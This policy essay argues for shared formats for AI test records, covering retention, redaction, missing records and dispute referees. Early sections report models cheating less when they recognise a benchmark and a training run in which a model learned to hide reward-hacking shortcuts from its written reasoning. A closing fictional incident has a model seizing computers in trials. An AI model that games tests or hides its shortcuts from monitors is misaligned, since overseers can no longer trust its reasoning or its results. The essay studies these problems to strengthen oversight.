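From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The company could do this because it knew exactly what the test would involve.

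A model may come to behave this way without anyone programming it to. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

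The Volkswagen case is an argument against fixing the test, but not against fixing how results are recorded. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem when they put portable equipment in the cars and measured the same pollutants on the road. Regulators could compare those readings with the laboratory results because both were in the same units. The regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done. Europe later added road tests to its approval process.

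Regulators could similarly publish the fields of a transcript while keeping the tasks secret and changing them often. This would stop a lab from preparing for particular tasks, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test.

### When the evidence itself comes under pressure

Google has reported a form of gaming that is harder to prevent. Developers train models partly by rewarding high scores, and a model may learn to get them through unintended shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

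Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small run that penalized the model's reasoning and was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

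Using transcripts as evidence could create the same pressure even if no lab trained a model to hide anything. Suppose a regulator counts every transcript in which a model writes about taking a shortcut, and a lab must choose between two versions of its model.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which it takes a shortcut | 10% | 15% |
| Share of those shortcuts it mentions | 90% | 40% |
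| Transcripts that count against the lab | 9% | 6% |

A lab that wanted the cleaner record would release version B, which takes shortcuts 50% more often than version A. If the lab repeated this choice with every new model, its transcripts would become steadily less informative. Hashes and signatures would not reveal the problem, because nobody would have altered a file.

The best reply is to base penalties only on what the model did, not on what it wrote while deciding. An auditor would still read the reasoning, but only to find trials that deserve a closer look. A format could also require the lab to declare whether it used written reasoning to reward a model or choose between versions. It should require the lab to keep the model's solutions and tool calls alongside the reasoning, since Google discovered its problem by comparing the two. peralice gives another reason to keep both. Fable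 5.2 had described some of its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first thought the grader's accusations of cheating were a bug.

This reply only partly works. A lab will prefer clean reasoning as long as regulators, journalists or customers may read it, whatever the official penalties are. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the lab's declaration, because there is no good way yet to check records of reinforcement learning.

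### Will companies record less?

Besides stolen weights and lost trade secrets, a lab may fear that good records will be used against it. It could respond by writing less down, deleting files sooner or avoiding tests that might have bad results. Wright and colleagues describe the same temptation for employers under Local Law 144. New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer that publishes a poor result may give evidence to people who want to sue, and no federal body has promised to protect the employer.

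Some evidence suggests that employers acted on this. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. People in the industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. They consider this pattern consistent with selective publication but can't prove it. Employers didn't hide every bad result, since Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits.

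A lab might make a similar calculation. If a damaging set of transcripts had a 5% chance of leading to a $50 million judgment, keeping it would cost the lab $2.5 million on average. If the penalty for losing the transcripts were $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53, the lab would save money by losing them.

But a lab can already make that choice without penalty if no rule requires it to keep the transcripts. Setting a fixed minimum and counting each missing trial as a successful attack would remove most of the benefit. So an agreed format should reduce the temptation to keep poor records of tests that a lab has to run.

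The objection is much stronger for tests that nobody requires. A format can make the lab keep the transcripts of its 400 promised trials, but it can't make the lab investigate a strange result that someone noticed. Regulators could encourage labs to investigate by offering lighter penalties for problems that labs find and report themselves, though this would also let some careless labs off lightly.

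### Capture and cost

Large labs can send staff to every meeting about a format, and they gain the most if it matches their existing systems. Industry lobbying shaped the definition of the tools covered by Local Law 144, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite. Companies also influence the science that regulators draw on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. A committee looking for experts on AI testing would struggle to avoid people with ties to these companies.

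A format could burden small developers even if nobody intended it to. A record-keeping system that cost $1 million a year would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 5% of the revenue of one earning $20 million. California avoids most of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have no revenue threshold, so cost is a more serious objection in Europe. Free software such as Inspect would help, as free checking tools did when companies began tagging their financial accounts.

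Delay wouldn't prevent capture, because without a public format, labs write the terms themselves in private contracts, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their evaluators. A published draft gives small developers and critics a chance to object, but they know less than the large labs about how frontier models work, so they may not notice when a harmless-looking definition favours one company.

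### What happened when Europe waited

The EU's Digital Services Act shows a risk of requiring disclosure before settling the format. The Act requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content, including how many items they remove. The largest platforms published their first reports in autumn 2023, using their own layouts and categories. Readers could not reliably compare platforms, because a difference in the numbers might only reflect different ways of counting.

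The European Commission adopted a common template in November 2024. Platforms had to collect data for it from July 2025, and the first reports based on it were due in early 2026. Platforms now fill in the same tables, use the same categories of illegal content and cover the same periods. The change took more than two years from the original reports, and it did not make the earlier ones comparable.

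Waiting let the Commission see what platforms reported before it chose the tables, which probably led to a better template. A platform that had kept its records could also, in principle, repair part of the loss by recounting them under the new categories, but an AI lab can't recount transcripts it has deleted.

Waiting to fix a format also shifts work onto outsiders. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's hiring audits and putting them into a common layout. They had to drop one report because its publisher took it offline before they had properly saved it.

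*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives a general reason not to wait. It distinguishes substantive rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from process rules, such as a requirement to print nutrition facts. Uncertainty about AI's risks can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Process rules also usually do less harm if they are mistaken.

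Requiring labs to keep their transcripts is clearly a process rule. Counting missing transcripts as successful attacks is closer to a substantive rule, because it could stop a lab from releasing a model. The argument for acting early is therefore stronger for rules about keeping records than for rules about what to conclude from them.

### Objections to any format, and objections to a closed one

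An open list with a review date would address much of the worry about lock-in. It would do little to relieve the pressure on written reasoning, perhaps the most serious objection, because that pressure comes from the consequences of the evidence, not the length of the list.

| Objection | Does it apply to any format? | What remains after the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Formal compliance | Yes | A complete file can still use a poor measure, and officials may not check it |
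| Lock-in | Mainly to a closed or permanent list | Labs may supply only the minimum |
| Gaming of tests | Mainly to a format that also fixes the tests | Models may recognise new tests too |
| Pressure on written reasoning | Yes, if clean transcripts benefit the lab | Outsiders can't easily verify how a lab trained or chose its model |
| Fewer records | Yes, if records can be used against the lab | Labs may avoid tests that nobody requires |
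| Cost | Mainly to a format that ignores a developer's size | Small developers may still struggle in the EU |
| Capture | Yes, but private contracts have the same problem | Large labs have much of the expertise |

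## Who should write the formats, and what would an agreement contain?

The risk of capture depends largely on who writes the format. It could be a regulator, a standards body, the drafters of a code of practice, a lab and its auditor in a private contract, an industry forum, or several governments together. All of them have already produced rules or guidance on testing AI, so we can compare how they work.

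### How long each author takes

Private contracts are the quickest option. Mowshowitz records that OpenAI's chief executive pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators on 12 September 2026, and that the company signed its four agreements just over nine weeks later, on 16 November.

The European Commission's regulation on evaluations and proceedings took effect about five months after the draft was published. The Commission opened the draft for public comment on 12 March 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final version took effect on 10 August. The Code of Practice took just over nine months, from an opening session in September 2024 attended by nearly 1,000 people (European Commission, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024) to the final text, which 13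 independent experts delivered in July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

Standards bodies have been much slower. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write standards supporting the AI Act. Euronews (2025) reported that these were due by August 2025 but had slipped to 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. National bodies were still commenting on the European logging standard in June. Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, says the hundreds of experts involved have had heated debates over working methods and who may take part. He sees a tension between meeting the deadline and reaching broad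 agreement on sound standards.

International work is slow too. The network of government AI institutes behind the NAAIMES guidance has ten members, including the EU, the United States and Japan. It was formed in November 2024 and took until July 2026 to finish its first best-practice document. A binding agreement looks much further off. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the United States opposes international regulation.

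### Who has a say, and who has influence

A contract between a lab and an evaluator is the fastest route, but it gives the public no say. It can reflect detailed knowledge of the lab's systems, but the lab chooses whom to invite. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators' ties to industry, thinks this gives labs leverage over evaluators, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back or hired. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, cannot address the incentive to secure future access, and that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

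Standards committees face similar complaints. The European Ombudsman handled a complaint from a group that had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee.

The Code's signatories have set up a taskforce that could draft an evidence format. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office chairs the taskforce, which is meant to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July meeting about monitoring models after release, copyright, and clauses that let a lab take more risk because a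 competitor has done so. It doesn't mention evidence formats. The taskforce has the right knowledge to draft one, but independent evaluators and critics would need to be included too.

| Author | Time taken so far | Legitimacy | Technical knowledge | Legal force | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Five months | Public officials, after public comment | Moderate | Binding, with fines | Moderate, since labs know more than officials |
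| Standards body | Over three years | National bodies comment, but critics question who takes part | High | Voluntary, but can create a legal presumption | High, since large companies can send more experts |
| Code of practice | Nine months | About 1,000 participants | High | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance | Moderate in drafting, higher in the taskforce |
| Contract | Nine weeks | The public has no say | Very high | Binds only those who sign | High, since the lab picks its evaluator |
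| Industry forum | Varies | Members speak for themselves | Very high | None | Very high |
| International agreement | 20 months for guidance | High among governments that join | Mixed | None so far | Lower for any one lab, but a powerful government can block it |

NIST is a public body, but its two drafts are voluntary and have no more legal force than advice from an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several large developers founded. The forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing with several kinds of prompt, and under both intended use and deliberate attack.

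No author does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. A regulator should set the rules where the two sides' interests conflict most, such as who may see a record and what happens if it is missing. Labs, evaluators and officials can draft the list of fields together through the Code, because they all need readable files. A standards body could then adopt the list after people have used it for a year or two. Contracts could add to these requirements but not weaken them.

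The Code's first review also provides a date to work towards. It should come by about the summer of 2027, since the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A fallback might help keep the drafters on schedule. The AI Act let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The experts finished about three weeks before that date, but it is hard to say how much the fallback mattered. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards it requested are late, and the standards bodies still missed their deadline.

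### What labs, evaluators and officials want

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, and for a way to connect national standards with international ones. OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

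Evaluators want more control over publication. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for the access that a lab gives senior staff who do similar risk assessments, and for funding that continues even if the findings are unflattering. A lab could redact only temporarily, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories want such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. An evidence format would suit that approach because a specific claim shows which records are relevant.

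Officials are still mostly asking questions. The European Commission is asking whether evaluators should face cooling-off periods and rotation, and whether a regulator should grade them. UK AISI reports that people at a meeting on best practice asked how flexible report templates should be, given the wide range of evaluations. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* goes somewhat further, proposing that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to replicate it.

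OpenAI and the evaluators could probably agree on a fixed delay before disclosing security flaws that attackers could exploit, but they will find it harder to agree on how much a lab may keep confidential. The Forum's letter covers access and independence at length but does not cover how long a lab must keep its records. Even an evaluator with full access would learn very little if the lab had already deleted its records.

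### The parts of an agreement

A workable agreement has to settle nine things. The settings below are suggestions.

| Part | The choice | A reasonable setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum record | A closed list of fields, or one that labs can extend | Require a short list, and let labs add fields and other evidence |
| Versions | A permanent text, or one that expires | Replace it at least every two years, and judge each test by the version in force when it began |
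| Retention | One period for everything, or several | Keep test records for ten years from the test, and users' conversations for much less |
| Access | The same access for every reader, or tiers | Mark each field for the public, for auditors and regulators, or for inspection on site |
| Redaction | Confidentiality in general, or listed grounds | List the grounds, and require a reason and an end date for each cut |
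| Missing records | An adverse inference, a shifted burden of proof, or both | Let the lab prove a lost result by other means, and count the rest against it |
| Effect of a complete file | Admissibility, a presumption, or full protection | Presume that the recorded events happened, unless someone shows otherwise |
| Technical disputes | The regulator decides, or a referee does | Appoint a referee for questions about the format |
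| Start date | Immediate use, or a trial run | Rehearse at least once before the rules take effect |

Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time and must sign each updated text separately, so a lab in trouble could leave just as a regulator became interested. The agreement's rule on versions should therefore let a lab withdraw only for future tests and keep the old rules in force for existing records.

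Storage costs are not a good reason for short retention periods. Suppose each of the 400 trials used a billion tokens, at about four bytes a token. The transcripts would take up 1.6 terabytes. If storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping them for ten years would cost

1,600 × $0.02 × 120 = $3,840.

Tiers of access already exist on a small scale. The Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. A transcript could carry similar marks. The public might see the number of attempts and the score, while any working attack code stayed on the lab's premises.

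The European Commission's regulation offers a useful timetable for redactions. If the Commission decides that it can disclose information a company claims is secret, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection if it gives reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. That gives the company time to go to court without letting it delay the process for months.

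### What follows from a missing record

A regulator that draws an adverse inference assumes a missing record would have hurt the lab, and decides how much weight to give that assumption. If the burden of proof shifts instead, the lab has to show by other means that it complied, or it loses the point. An adverse inference is harder for a lab to predict because it leaves more to the regulator's discretion.

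A combined rule would be more predictable. The lab could first try to prove each lost result with substitute evidence, such as an auditor's backup. Any trial whose result it could not prove would count as a successful attack. The lab should be allowed to use substitute evidence only if it reports the loss promptly, so that it has a reason to disclose losses.

Such a rule may be hard to impose in Europe. The Commission normally has to prove an infringement before it can fine a company, and a court might reject a format that reversed that burden. A safer rule would make losing a required record a breach in itself, with its own modest penalty. The Commission would then have to prove only that the record was missing. Labs could still accept the stricter counting rule voluntarily when they publish their promises.

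Hiding a loss would be risky in any case. The regulation requires a provider's evidence on preliminary findings to be correct, complete and not misleading, and the Commission can reopen a case it closed based on incomplete information.

### Admissible evidence or a presumption of compliance

Evidence is admissible if the decision-maker may consider it. A presumption goes further by requiring the decision-maker to accept a point unless somebody disproves it. European law already offers companies something like both. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the rules the standard covers, but only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and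 more legal certainty.

Some invented numbers show why a conforming file should not protect a lab completely. Suppose that 80 of 100 labs keep a promise. Of those 80, 95% produce a complete file in the right format, and so do 40% of the 20 that broke the promise. That makes

76 + 8 = 84

complete files, and eight of them, or nearly 10%, belong to labs that broke the promise. If the file were conclusive, the regulator could do nothing about those eight, even if an employee came forward with proof. (The AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, Mätzler notes.)

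A narrower presumption seems better. If a file meets the format, the regulator should presume that the listed trials took place on the listed model with the recorded results. It should not presume that the trials were good enough or that the model is safe. The regulator could rebut the presumption with a computing bill, an outside log or a witness. A lab could still submit a file that did not meet the format, but would have to prove it was genuine.

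This would reward labs for the work. If a conforming file were merely admissible, a careful lab would have little advantage over one that sent a memo.

### Can a compliance tool be evidence?

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation known as LawAI, has published a proposal that would give labs a larger reward. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running evaluations, watching for incidents and filing reports. Regulators could approve particular tools, and a company that used one properly would receive some form of favourable treatment. They suggest three possibilities:

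- fewer or less invasive inspections
- a rebuttable presumption that the company complied while it was using the tool
- conclusive evidence that it took reasonable care, which would block negligence suits

A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool incomplete or misleading information, or manipulated the tool into wrongly approving something. O'Keefe and Frazier would also want several competing suppliers, so that no one supplier could charge high prices, and good evidence that the tools achieve the intended safety results.

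They connect this to the timing of regulation. Under what they call an automatability trigger, a law would take effect only once a tool made compliance cheap. Their sample law controls the export of models that could help someone engineer a pathogen. It would take effect once a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1%. They concede that the danger might arrive before the tool exists.

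There is little reason to delay record-keeping, because testing software such as Inspect already writes the records automatically. The proposal is more useful for expensive work, such as checking thousands of transcripts for signs of cheating.

The proposal would not remove the need for an evidence format, since a regulator would still have to establish that the company had used the tool properly. That requires records of which version ran, what it had access to and how often the company ran it. The last of these matters because of the error rate. If a tool wrongly cleared a dangerous model 1% of the time, and a lab submitted 20 slightly different versions, the chance of at least one false clearance would be

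1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18,

assuming independent errors. The lab could then release the version that passed. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves note a related danger, which is that a malicious developer could use such a tool's verdicts to train a model to engineer pathogens.

A rebuttable presumption therefore seems reasonable for routine tasks, provided the tool logs every submission. Conclusive protection against negligence suits seems premature while AI graders and monitors still make so many mistakes. It would also give the lab less reason to act on a danger its staff noticed but the tool missed.

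### A referee and a rehearsal

Somebody has to decide whether a file is readable, whether a redaction fits a listed ground and whether a backup is an adequate substitute for a lost transcript. OpenAI has included dispute resolution in its protocols for embedded assessors, but those cover only the assessors it has signed up. In Europe, the AI Act's scientific panel is an obvious candidate to settle these questions. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

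The panel is not fully neutral, however, because the Commission may appoint its members directly to evaluate models on its behalf. A provider can object that an expert lacks independence, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment. The agreement could solve this by barring anyone who referees a dispute from investigating or working for the same lab for, say, two years. The referee would need to rule quickly, perhaps within ten working days, and only on the format. The regulator and the courts would still decide what the law requires.

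The Commission is already testing another AI Act format. From 2 December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk reports that the AI Office published a draft template for these assessments more than a year ahead, invited comments until 15 January 2027 and asked for volunteers to try it out. These organisations will have to use the template once it is final.

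The parties could rehearse handing over test records, using an old model whose release nobody disputes. The auditor would first secretly remove a few transcripts and alter others, and the lab would then deliver the file as if a regulator had demanded it. The parties would learn how long delivery took, how many of the planted faults the reviewers found, and which fields nobody understood. They could then correct the format before a dispute gave anyone a stake in it.

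### An invented incident, from alert to finding

The following example is fictional, including the lab, the events and the numbers, and no such agreement exists. In the example, the agreement has been in force since January 2028, and the lab has made the same promise as before, to run 400 trials and withhold the model if more than 10% succeed.

| Date | Event | Record produced | Still open to argument |
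|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2028 | The lab registers its 400 trials with the auditor | Test plan, hash of the weights, and a definition of success as "control of the target computer" | Whether fifty steps per trial are enough |
| 3 March | The trials end with 24 successes, and the lab releases the model three days later | Transcripts, scores and a hash of the whole set | Whether the model recognised the test |
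| 12 September | A monitor flags a customer's agent entering another company's network | Alert and agent log, both locked against deletion | Whether the customer had asked for this |
| 14 September | The lab informs the AI Office | Incident notice | Whether a break-in on three computers is one incident |
| 19 September | The lab discovers that a storage fault has destroyed 30 transcripts | Loss notice | Whether it should have noticed sooner |
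| 2 October | The AI Office asks for the test file | Request for information | Whether the request covers later versions of the model |
| 16 October | The lab delivers the file | Signed file and a list of 61 redactions | Whether nine of the redactions protect real secrets |
| 30 October | The referee restores the nine passages and accepts the auditor's backup for 18 lost trials | Written ruling | Whether the other 12 trials failed |
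| 20 November | The auditor reports | Recount and regraded trials | Whether two borderline trials succeeded |
| 11 December | The Commission sends preliminary findings | Statement of the suspected breaches | Whether the lab broke its promise |
| 15 January 2029 | The lab replies | Written observations and evidence | How to read the definition of success |
| 26 February | The Commission decides | Final decision | Whether the test was a fair one |

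The hash of the released model matches the one from February, so nobody argues about which model the lab tested. The dispute is about the count. The 18 recovered transcripts all show failures, and the 370 that survived contain the 24 recorded successes. The 12 unproved trials count as successes under the agreement. The auditor also finds three trials that the grader had marked as failures although the model had taken control. The total is

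24 + 12 + 3 = 39,

just within the limit of 40.

In two more trials, the model obtained an administrator's password but ran out of steps before using it. If both count as successes, the total is 41 and the lab should have withheld the model. The Commission counts them in its preliminary findings. The lab replies that, under the definition it registered before the first trial, obtaining a password is not the same as controlling a computer. The Commission accepts this and finds that the lab kept its promise. It separately finds that the lab failed to keep 12 required records.

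The figure of 39 settles whether the lab complied, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do. Of the 388 trials with usable records, 27 succeeded, or about 7%. Even that may understate the success rate in real use, because the customer's agent took 180 steps to break in and the test allowed only 50. The lab had promised nothing about the number of steps, so whether 50 was enough falls under its general duty to assess serious risks. The records don't show how the model would perform with more steps, so the AI Office can argue that its information on this point is insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92 and rerun the trials with 200 steps.
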